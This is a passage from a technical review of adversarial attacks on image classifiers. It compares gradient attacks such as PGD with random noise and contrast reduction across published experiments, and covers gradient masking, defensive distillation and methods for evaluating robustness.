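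More recent measurements support the assumption that boundaries bend little in random directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature on CIFAR-10 and found much less in random subspaces than in subspaces built from adversarial perturbations. Near adversarial examples, the boundaries of normally trained networks tended to bend away from the image, which on average makes noise less effective than against a flat boundary.

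They also found 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close to the image. Random noise still lies mostly outside the subspace these directions span, because the component of a random CIFAR-10 perturbation in any given 50-dimensional subspace has only about 13% of the perturbation's length, √(50/3,072).

Sutton and colleagues counted how often noise changed the label. For each image, they found the smallest successful perturbation along a gradient direction, then drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 5 or 10 times as long. The small CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST networks each separated two classes, and the ImageNet network, ResNet-50, had 1,000 classes. Fashion-MNIST images show clothing and have 784 pixels, as MNIST images do. The table compares the share of images whose label noise changed with the share expected if the decision boundary were flat.

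| Dataset | Noise length | Measured | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 times | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 times | 57% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 times | 2.6% | under 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 times | 41% | under 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 10 times | 2.5% | under 0.1% |

These results confirm that noise has to be many times longer than a gradient perturbation, but noise did far better on CIFAR-10 than the flat-boundary formula predicts. Part of the difference may be that the gradient search missed a closer error, in which case the true r was smaller and the noise was more than ten times as long as r. Curved boundaries may explain some of the rest. The √d factor is therefore useful for estimating the scale of the gap, but it poorly predicts whether noise will fool a network on a particular image.

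### Why contrast reduction follows a different rule

The 2016 theorems of Fawzi and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses directions at random, independently of the image. Contrast reduction moves the image x towards a grey image t, so its direction, t − x, depends entirely on the image.

In the linear case, the size of the perturbation that contrast reduction needs depends on the angle between t − x and the loss gradient. Let c be the cosine of that angle. Moving a distance ε towards grey brings the image εc closer to the boundary, so the attack needs a length of r/c. If c is zero or negative, it never succeeds. With r = 1.5 and a budget of 2, c must be at least 0.75, so the angle can be at most 41 degrees. In the four-pixel example where contrast reduction needed 17 times the smallest perturbation, c is 0.058.

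The attack also stops at uniform grey, so it can succeed only if r/c is no greater than the image's distance from grey. For a linear model, this means the model must give the uniform grey image a different label from the original.

The images with vertical and horizontal lines show how much c can vary. They are mostly black, so fading them towards mid-grey makes them brighter, and the linear classifier uses only brightness. At 2,500 pixels, c is 0.96 for a horizontal-line image, and contrast reduction needs a perturbation of length 0.104, where the minimum is 0.1. For a vertical-line image, the same fading moves the score further from the boundary, so the attack never works. In both classes, noise needs a length of at least 1.5 to change the label in 1% of draws.

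Noise can also depend on the image, as when Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels. On some images with many such pixels, VGG-19 withstood noise with a larger norm than the theory's upper limit. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, which would make the noise direction correlated with the decision boundary instead of random.

Ordinary noise also depends on the image once it is clipped, because clipping shifts the image towards grey. For clipped Gaussian noise of length 2 on MNIST, this shift has length 1.1. If c is 0.1, the shift moves the image 0.11 closer to a flat boundary, while the remaining random part of the noise typically moves it only about 0.06 towards or away from the boundary.

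### Do noise errors and adversarial examples have the same cause?

The √d result can make adversarial examples look strange, since a model may withstand long random perturbations and fail on a tiny chosen one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a model's errors in noise already imply that adversarial examples are nearby. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel fools a linear model with probability μ, the boundary is at distance

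r = σ · Z(μ)

where Z(μ) is the value that a standard normal number exceeds with probability μ. This is the noise formula solved for r, with ε replaced by the typical noise length σ√d. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5. If 1% of such draws cause errors, a flat boundary must be only 0.23 away.

The team tested this relationship on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. In most cases, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction based on the noise errors. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with boundaries farther away than predicted.

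The formula describes one boundary at a time. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. Under the formula, that rate implies a distance of 0.246, and PGD found the label at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem that holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. If the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the noisy images are within σ · Z(μ) of an error. The theorem does not determine how close the clean image is to an error. In principle, a model could make many mistakes at a distance of 5.5 from the clean image and none within a distance of 5. The claim about clean images therefore depends on the experiments.

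Training results partly support a shared cause for noise errors and adversarial examples. Training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to adversarial examples, and adversarial training reduced errors in noise. However, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues became more robust to small perturbations without improving in noise. The shared cause also doesn't extend to every image corruption. On CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, an adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for a normally trained one.

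Even if noise errors and adversarial examples have the same cause, reducing noise errors moves the boundary only a little. On a flat boundary with σ = 0.1, lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million increases the distance to the boundary, r, from 0.23 to 0.48. A model could pass almost any noise test and still have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.5.

Later studies disagree about how much noise training helps. Sutton and colleagues found that training on even large random perturbations did little to protect CIFAR-10 networks from adversarial attacks and greatly reduced their accuracy. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task with nearly unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors occurred mostly near the true border between classes, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the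 attacker to images that belong to the task removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

The amount of data may explain part of this disagreement. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

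## How often does each attack succeed in experiments?

Only one study, published by Siddique and Hoque at the DATE electronic design conference in 2022, appears to have run all six attacks on the same networks. They tested ten variants: FGM, BIM, PGD and repeated uniform noise in both norms, and contrast reduction and repeated Gaussian noise in l2 only. They used LeNet-5 on MNIST and AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. These networks date from 1998 and 2012, so the absolute numbers are mainly of historical interest.

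### LeNet-5 on MNIST

LeNet-5 with exact arithmetic correctly classifies 98% of unaltered MNIST test images. The first table extends the earlier l∞ results to larger budgets and adds results for uniform noise.

| Attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 77% | 61% | 11% | about 10% |
| BIM | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 98% | 98% | 95% | 48% |

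The second table shows its accuracy under attacks with an l2 budget.

| Attack | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| BIM | 94% | 86% | 69% |
| PGD | 95% | 91% | 81% |
| Gaussian noise | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Uniform noise | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Contrast reduction | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In l∞, BIM lowers the network's accuracy by 44 points at a budget of 0.2, and FGM lowers it by 37 points at 0.25. Uniform noise has no visible effect at either budget and lowers accuracy by 50 points only at a budget of 1. In l2, at the largest budget of 2, BIM lowers accuracy by 29 points, PGD by 17 and FGM by 9. Noise and contrast reduction leave the rounded accuracy unchanged at that budget, which for noise fits the √d gap.

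Between budgets of 0.2 and 0.25, accuracy falls from 59% to 0% under PGD and from 54% to 0% under BIM. This is odd because accuracy usually declines more gradually. The paper doesn't discuss the drop, and its grids don't include margins of error.

BIM also does better than PGD wherever the two differ. Siddique and Hoque generated the images with Foolbox but don't report the number of steps or noise draws. If they used the default settings, PGD may have done worse because its steps cover a short total distance.

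### Images made on one network and tested on another

Siddique and Hoque computed every adversarial image on a full-precision network. They then rounded that network's numbers to 8 bits (quantisation) and tested the images on the rounded copy. The accuracies in both tables therefore come from a transfer attack, with the full-precision network as the surrogate.

Quantisation did not reduce LeNet-5's accuracy on unaltered images, and the paper attributes to it a 58-point gain in accuracy under l∞ PGD at a budget of 0.2. The quantised network scored 59%, so the full-precision network must have scored about 1%. PGD therefore fooled the full-precision network, which it was attacking, on about 99% of the images that network had classified correctly. The same adversarial images fooled the quantised copy only about 40% of the time.

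The survey *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2022) notes that low-precision networks generally keep higher accuracy under attack than full-precision networks with the same structure. But an attacker with white-box access could target the quantised network directly. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker would have to approximate the gradient, usually by ignoring the rounding when differentiating. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 58-point gain would remain under such an attack.

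The mismatch between the two networks probably affects repeated noise less than it affects gradient attacks. The noise attack uses the full-precision network to choose which draw to keep, and a draw that barely fools one network may not fool the other. The mismatch doesn't affect contrast reduction with a fixed budget, which produces the same image for every network. The true gap between gradient attacks and the other attacks is therefore probably wider than the tables show.

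### AlexNet on CIFAR-10

The paper leaves out most of its gradient results for CIFAR-10 but reports results for noise and contrast reduction. AlexNet with exact arithmetic classifies 80% of unaltered images correctly. Gaussian noise, uniform noise and contrast reduction each lower this to 73% at an l2 budget of 2, a success rate of about 9%.

On MNIST, these attacks had no success with the same budget, even though that budget allows twice as much change per pixel value there. A network that is only 80% accurate probably has many more images close to a decision boundary.

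Uniform noise in l∞ lowers AlexNet's accuracy to 74% at a budget of 0.05, 47% at 0.2, 8% at 0.5 and zero at 1. The result at 0.05 agrees well with the l2 results, because uniform noise with that l∞ budget has an l2 length of about 1.6 on CIFAR-10.

The only gradient results for CIFAR-10 come from a separate test of how well attacks transfer between networks. Siddique and Hoque computed BIM images on the exact AlexNet with an l∞ budget of 0.05 and tested them on an AlexNet with inexact arithmetic. Accuracy fell from 53% to 10%, a success rate of 81%. Uniform noise with the same budget had a success rate of about 8% on the exact AlexNet. This comparison is only rough because the inexact AlexNets in the noise tests started at 78% to 80% accuracy, and Siddique and Hoque don't explain why this one started at 53%.

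In the same test on MNIST, BIM images computed on LeNet-5 lowered the accuracy of an inexact LeNet-5 from 98% to 97%, while those computed on AlexNet lowered it to 9%. Siddique and Hoque conclude that attacks transfer better when the attacker doesn't know the target's structure. But attacks usually transfer better between similar networks, so a difference in how the researchers prepared the two sets of images seems a more likely explanation.

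### Do approximate multipliers protect a network?

Siddique and Hoque mainly studied approximate multipliers, which are circuits that save energy by allowing small errors in multiplication. *Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2020) had proposed using them to protect networks from adversarial attacks.

The approximate multiplier contains a simplified adder. An exact adder takes two bits and an incoming carry, and returns a sum bit and a new carry. The simplified version copies one input bit to the sum and the other to the new carry, and ignores the incoming carry. It gets both outputs right for four of the eight possible inputs. In a test with 100 million random multiplications, the approximate product was larger in absolute value than the exact one 96% of the time.

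Guesmi and colleagues report that these multipliers reduced attack success rates by an average of 87% on LeNet-5 and 71.5% on AlexNet, without retraining. Attackers with full access to the approximate network could still fool it, but they needed a perturbation about 1.6 times as large.

Siddique and Hoque tested eight other approximate multipliers on LeNet-5 and found that they did not generally protect the network. Under l∞ BIM at a budget of 0.2, the networks with approximate multipliers scored between 23% and 56%, compared with 54% for the exact network. The paper links poor robustness to large average errors. For example, the network with the L40 multiplier, whose average error is 1.54%, lost 67 points, while the one with JQQ, whose average error is 1.12%, lost 56.

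These results show that approximation isn't a defence in general, but they don't refute the measurements of Guesmi and colleagues, who used a different circuit.

*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) ran FGSM, BIM and PGD with six more multiplier configurations. On two larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack ranged from 12 percentage points higher with approximate multipliers than with the exact one to 30 points lower.

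On LeNet-5, the gains were about 1.56 points. All the LeNet-5 changes that Askarizadeh and colleagues report are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they tested 64 images. A gain of 1.56 points would then mean one image. They didn't test noise or contrast reduction, so their work doesn't help explain the most surprising result in the earlier study.

### A network that failed under contrast reduction

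With an l2 budget of 1.5, contrast reduction lowered the accuracy of the exact LeNet-5 by only 0.06%, but Siddique and Hoque report a 53% loss for one network with approximate multipliers. They identify it in the text as the L40 network. In their published grid, however, L40 scores 87%, and the large drop is in the network with the JV3 multiplier, which scores 45%.

The figure of 53 also seems to come from subtracting JV3's 45% accuracy under attack from the exact network's clean accuracy of 98%. JV3's own clean accuracy is 93%, so the attack lowered it by 48 points, a success rate of 52%.

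The JV3 network's accuracy rises and falls as the budget grows. It is 89% at a budget of 0.25, 97% at 0.5, 77% at 1, 45% at 1.5 and 51% at 2. In a preliminary experiment with another multiplier, L1G, LeNet-5 lost more than 75% of its accuracy at a budget of around 0.5. On a typical digit, that budget lightens a black pixel by less than five brightness levels out of 255.

Drawing on Guesmi and colleagues, Siddique and Hoque suggest that a multiplier's error depends on the exact bits it receives, so a slight change in a pixel can make the error jump. Later layers may then cancel the error or pass it on. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by tracing errors through the network. The paper's rule that networks with higher clean accuracy are more robust also fails here, because the JV3 network has higher clean accuracy than the L40 network but loses far more accuracy under attack.

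Gaussian and uniform noise with an l2 budget of 2 leave the JV3 network at 93%. The difference from contrast reduction may come from how each attack changes the black pixels that make up most of an MNIST image. Contrast reduction turns them all the same dark grey, so the circuit may make the same error hundreds of times, and the errors add up. Noise gives the pixels many different values, so the errors may partly cancel.

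If this is right, the cause is a hardware fault that any faint grey background could trigger. Testing the network on ordinary digits with slightly different grey backgrounds would help check this.

### PGD and random noise on current networks

The best recent data for comparing PGD with noise come from the ResNet-18 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results, converted to success rates. AutoAttack is a standard suite of several strong attacks, and it succeeds on an image if any of them does. The noise columns show how often a single draw of uniform noise makes a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

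| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | One draw, radius 0.03 | One draw, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9% | 100% | 100% | 2.4% | 52.9% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.9% | 29.5% |
| With PGD examples | 83.8% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 0.4% | 5.2% |

The PGD budget is probably about 0.03 in l∞, which matches the radius used in adversarial training. On the network trained with PGD examples, PGD succeeds on 41% of images, while a noise draw with four times the radius succeeds 5% of the time.

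Zhang and colleagues did not run a repeated noise attack, but their data can be used to bound its success rate. A hundred noise draws at radius 0.03 would fool the normally trained network on between 9% and 67% of the images it had classified correctly, as calculated earlier.

The same calculation works for the network trained with PGD examples. A single draw has more than a 1% chance of success on 2.0% of its images, more than 5% on 1.3%, and more than 10% on just under 1%. The average chance is 0.37%. These figures imply that a hundred draws would fool between 2% and 24% of the images, well below the 41% that PGD fools.

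Other forms of adversarial training give similar results. Across the six methods Zhang and colleagues tested on ResNet-18, PGD succeeds on 27% to 45% of correctly classified images and AutoAttack on 35% to 49%. A single noise draw at radius 0.03 succeeds at most 0.7% of the time. The full benchmark covers 229 models and seven datasets, and training on random perturbations gives almost no protection against AutoAttack on any of them.

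*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) also compares gradient attacks with random noise of equal size. Its networks predict brain responses to images, so it has no misclassification rates. The noise barely changed the networks' predictions.

### One step, several steps and larger budgets

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports FGSM and PGD results for two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained normally. Their accuracies on clean images are typical of ImageNet. The paper gives the size of each change as a signal-to-noise ratio, which the table shows as a root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

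| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM success, change of 0.19 | PGD success, change of 0.013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 77% | almost 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 35% | 88% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 42% | 94% |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.8% | 39% | 92% |

FGSM changes the images about 15 times as much as PGD but fools the networks less often. This fits the earlier finding that the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide for large changes.

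The same data include JPEG compression, a useful control because it isn't designed to fool a network. It changes the images nearly three times as much as PGD does, but lowers accuracy by only 9 to 14 points, compared with 67 to 75 points for PGD.

Even against adversarially trained networks, PGD's success rate rises so quickly with the budget that it means little unless the exact budget is given. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) ran 20 steps of PGD on five such networks, three DenseNets and two ResNets, with clean accuracies of 61% to 65%. Their sizes suggest that they are ImageNet models, and the budgets of 1 to 5 are probably brightness levels out of 255. PGD succeeded on 23% to 25% of correctly classified images at a budget of 1, on 76% to 79% at 4 and on 85% to 87% at 5.

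### What is missing for contrast reduction

No published test seems to compare PGD with fixed-budget contrast reduction on the same current network at equal l2 length, and no recent test seems to cover all six attacks on one network. The benchmark by Dong and colleagues includes FGSM, BIM and the Boundary Attack, but neither random noise nor contrast reduction.

Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*. They tested DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes. The model's accuracy was 80.9% on unaltered images and averaged 26.3% under adversarial attack.

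They also measured its accuracy on a corruption benchmark with five levels of severity. Between the mildest and most severe levels, accuracy falls from 72.3% to 19.5% under contrast reduction and from 74.3% to 16.1% under Gaussian noise. Severe corruption can therefore lower accuracy as much as the average attack does, but the severity levels, as in other corruption benchmarks, are not limits on the perturbation's norm.

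Akkaya and colleagues then modified the network to process only selected parts of each image. When the target was to process half of the image, average accuracy under attack rose to 33.3%, but accuracy under the most severe contrast reduction fell to 14.6%. Ford and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with adversarial training.

Ambati and colleagues report much higher success rates for simple attacks. On three ImageNet networks, PGD fooled the model on every sample, and the weaker black-box attacks, which include Gaussian noise and contrast reduction, succeeded on at least 65%. These rates cover only the samples in their dataset of adversarial images, so the selection may have raised them. The noise result is also hard to explain given the stated budgets. The largest l2 budget is 10, which allows an average change of less than seven brightness levels on a 224 by 224 colour image, and random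 noise that faint rarely changes a label.

### Success rates by attack and budget

Most of the success rates in this table are converted from published accuracies. The LeNet-5 and AlexNet rows are for 8-bit networks, and the gradient attacks in those rows are transfer attacks. The rates for a hundred noise draws are calculated limits. Attacks can be compared directly only between rows with the same network and norm.

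| Attack | Norm and budget | Network and dataset | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | l∞, 0.2 to 0.25 | LeNet-5, MNIST | 21% to 38% | Siddique and Hoque |
| FGM | l2, 2 | LeNet-5, MNIST | 9% | Siddique and Hoque |
| BIM | l∞, 0.2 to 0.25 | LeNet-5, MNIST | 45% to 100% | Siddique and Hoque |
| BIM | l2, 2 | LeNet-5, MNIST | 30% | Siddique and Hoque |
| PGD | l∞, 0.2 to 0.25 | LeNet-5, MNIST | 40% to 100% | Siddique and Hoque |
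| PGD | l2, 2 | LeNet-5, MNIST | 17% | Siddique and Hoque |
| PGD, 20 steps | l∞, probably 0.03 | ResNet-18, normal training, CIFAR-10 | 100% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps | l∞, probably 0.03 | ResNet-18, six kinds of adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 27% to 45% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps | l∞, probably 1/255 to 5/255 | Five adversarially trained networks, probably ImageNet | 23% to 87% | *Defense That Attacks* |
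| Uniform noise | l∞, 0.2 to 0.25 | LeNet-5, MNIST | about 0% | Siddique and Hoque |
| Uniform noise | l∞, 1 | LeNet-5, MNIST | 51% | Siddique and Hoque |
| Uniform noise | l∞, 0.05 to 0.5 | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 8% to 90% | Siddique and Hoque |
| Uniform noise, 100 draws | l∞, 0.03 | ResNet-18, normal training, CIFAR-10 | between 9% and 67% | calculated from Zhang and colleagues |
| Uniform noise, 100 draws | l∞, 0.03 | ResNet-18, trained with PGD examples, CIFAR-10 | between 2% and 24% | calculated from Zhang and colleagues |
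| Gaussian or uniform noise | l2, 2 | LeNet-5, MNIST | about 0% | Siddique and Hoque |
| Gaussian or uniform noise | l2, 2 | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 9% | Siddique and Hoque |
| Contrast reduction | l2, 2 | LeNet-5, MNIST | about 0% | Siddique and Hoque |
| Contrast reduction | l2, 2 | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 9% | Siddique and Hoque |
| Contrast reduction | l2, 1.5 | LeNet-5 with JV3 multipliers, MNIST | 52% | Siddique and Hoque |

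## When does a gradient attack fail where noise or contrast reduction succeeds?

A gradient attack fails when the gradient doesn't lead towards an error, or when the attack follows a useful gradient poorly. Neither problem affects noise or fixed-budget contrast reduction, because they don't use the gradient. A model can therefore withstand FGM, BIM and PGD and still make errors within the budget that random draws find. Researchers call this gradient masking when the model's gradients cause it.

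### How a gradient becomes useless

Multiplying the four-pixel model's score by 100 masks its gradient. The original image now scores 30 instead of 0.3, but no score changes sign, so every image keeps its label. The probability of class A rises to within about 10⁻¹³ of 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. Each slope is multiplied by one minus this probability, so software that uses the rounded value gets a gradient of zero.

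FGSM and l∞ BIM then leave the image unchanged, and PGD makes progress only if its random start lands near the decision boundary. Randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 still has a three in sixteen chance of changing the label, so at least one of a hundred draws will almost certainly change it.

Saturated outputs like these are one cause of masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe several others:

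- **Rounding and similar operations.** If a network rounds its pixels to a few levels, small changes have no effect until a pixel jumps to the next level. The derivative is zero almost everywhere.
- **Randomness.** If a defence transforms each image at random, the gradient differs from one run to the next, and a single sample may point the wrong way.
- **Very long computations.** Some defences run the image through a network many times. The gradient is then a product of many derivatives, which can become extremely small or large.

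Training can also mask gradients unintentionally. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that weak forms of adversarial training can defeat FGSM by turning the gradient near each image in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

An attack may also fail on a model with good gradients because it takes too few steps or steps of the wrong size, as with Foolbox's default PGD on a linear model. With an l∞ budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps of one brightness level. They recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the attack's success rate doesn't rise.

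*MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, reports such a check. Robust accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps of PGD and 52.13% after 200. This is good evidence that 40 steps were enough, but weaker evidence against gradient masking, because extra steps also don't help an attack when the gradient is zero.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a well-documented case of masking through saturated outputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it as a way to make networks less sensitive to small changes. It uses the softmax function, which converts logits z into probabilities, with an added constant T called the temperature:

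probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using these probabilities in place of the ordinary labels.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network.

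Papernot and colleagues found that distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced the success rate of a targeted attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. Distillation reduced gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with eight for the undistilled network.

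An earlier test of defensive distillation used a saliency-map attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, rather than FGM, BIM or PGD. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against FGSM. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient shouldn't stop it, but a gradient that the computer rounds to zero does.

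Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the small gradients to the softmax used in distillation. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At test time it no longer divides them, so the probabilities saturate. The absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

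Dividing the logits by 100 again restores the gradient without changing any label. With this correction and a simpler rule for choosing pixels, the saliency-map attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels, but Carlini and Wagner had adapted it to distilled networks.

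In a longer paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked the logits directly. To reach target class t, their l2 attack reduces the gap between the largest other logit and the target's logit:

maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ

This gap still has a useful slope when the probabilities are saturated. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. The table gives the average perturbation size for randomly chosen target classes.

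| Norm and dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| l2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| l∞, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| l∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. On CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled the distances, but an l2 distance of 0.60 is still a root-mean-square change of less than three brightness levels. On MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 didn't change the average l2 distance. Dividing the logits by the temperature didn't make FGSM work again, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

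### What it means when noise beats PGD

A white-box attacker can also draw random noise, so within the same norm and budget the best white-box attack is at least as good as noise. If noise fools a model on an image where PGD fails, PGD has missed a misclassified input inside the region it searched, either because the attack is faulty or because the gradients are masked.

Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs:

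- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack that doesn't use gradients beats a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine-learning systems for voting, found some of these signs in a ResNet-20. With an l∞ budget of 1, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. On one dataset, accuracy was still 16% under the momentum version of BIM. On another, FGSM reduced accuracy to zero but PGD did not. The paper attributes these results to gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss.

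For the noise check, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 draws per image. If each draw has a 0.01% chance of finding an error, 10,000 draws have a 63% chance of finding at least one, compared with 1% for Foolbox's default of 100 draws. Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because PGD may have a much higher success rate than noise overall and still fail on some images that noise fools. Those images can help the tester find the fault.

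*Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that try to remove a perturbation by compressing the image. Under 400 steps of PGD with a large budget, all failed except one based on a compression model called Hyperprior. Replacing that model's gradient with random noise gave comparable results, which suggests that the gradient contained little useful information.

Other recent evaluations compare PGD with attacks stronger than noise. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from random samples. SPSA beat PGD only on a model with a Laplace kernel, which the paper takes as evidence of gradient masking in that model. Each estimate used only 16 samples, so the other models passed a fairly easy test. *Fluently Lying* (2026) treats surrogate attacks that beat white-box attacks as the main sign of masking. White-box attacks beat surrogate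 attacks on its object detector, but the paper leaves testing with query-based attacks to later work.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cautions that PGD results depend heavily on the settings and implementation. It cites AutoAttack, which revealed much lower robustness in many models that had seemed reliable.

### When the comparison misleads

Noise can appear to beat PGD because the two attacks use different norms. In Siddique and Hoque's tests at ε = 1, l∞ noise lowered LeNet-5's accuracy far more than l2 PGD did. The noise was many times larger in the l2 norm, so this result isn't evidence of gradient masking.

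Contrast reduction should also be compared with PGD at the same budget. If contrast reduction with an l2 budget of 2 fools a model on an image where l2 PGD with the same budget fails, PGD has missed an error. But the search versions of contrast reduction can continue to uniform grey, an l2 distance of about 14 from an MNIST digit, and an error that far away doesn't show that PGD missed one within 2. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack refutes a claim of robustness only if it stays within the limits the claim specifies.

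The network with approximate multipliers that failed under contrast reduction isn't a clear case of masking either, because Siddique and Hoque computed their gradients on a different network.

*Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers* (2020) reports that two modified networks did exceptionally well against the Boundary Attack, uniform noise and a single-pixel attack, but not against Gaussian noise. The comparison doesn't include gradient attacks, so it can't show whether noise causes errors that PGD doesn't.

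Models with random outputs can make noise look stronger than it is. A model that randomly misclassifies a clean image 2% of the time will probably do so at least once in a hundred queries, even if the noise has no effect. The tester should query the same noisy image several more times before counting it as a success.

Passing the noise check is weak evidence of robustness because noise is a poor attack on images with many pixels. On MNIST with a flat decision boundary, even 10,000 noise draws need a perturbation about seven times the size of the smallest successful one. If a model with masked gradients has its nearest errors at an l2 distance of 1.5, noise and PGD will probably both fail at a budget of 2, and the comparison will look normal. Testing a range of budgets helps because PGD should start to succeed at a much smaller budget than noise.

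Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could pass them all and some of the strongest defences don't meet every one. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows how a checklist can become a formality. It turns the five warning signs into a pass-or-fail table and argues that its defence passes the random-sampling item because FGSM and PGD fool the network. Their success doesn't rule out noise succeeding on images where those attacks fail.

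### Repairing the gradient attack

The right fix depends on why the gradient attack failed. If the model's outputs are saturated, the attacker can use a loss based on the logits, as Carlini and Wagner did. If the attack hasn't converged, more steps, a different step size or several random starts may be enough.

For rounding and other operations without a useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the model unchanged to compute its output, but replaces the problematic operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If an operation g returns something close to its input, the simplest approximation treats its output as equal to its input:

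∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Suppose the original four-pixel model first rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. Its true gradient is then zero, but this approximation recovers (−0.85, 0.43, −0.43, 0.85). One sign step of 0.1 changes the label. On real defences, the approximate gradient is less accurate and the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation to compute the output as well made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective.

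Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, used the same shortcut on networks that turn every pixel black or white. They also ran label-only attacks, which masking can't affect, with Gaussian noise as a baseline. For each image, they kept the most effective attack.

An attacker facing a random defence averages the gradient over many random draws at every step, which works because the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the randomness to a single value, because if the attack still fails, it has another fault.

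If a defence runs a long optimisation on each image, the attacker can avoid differentiating through it by searching only among images that the optimisation leaves unchanged.

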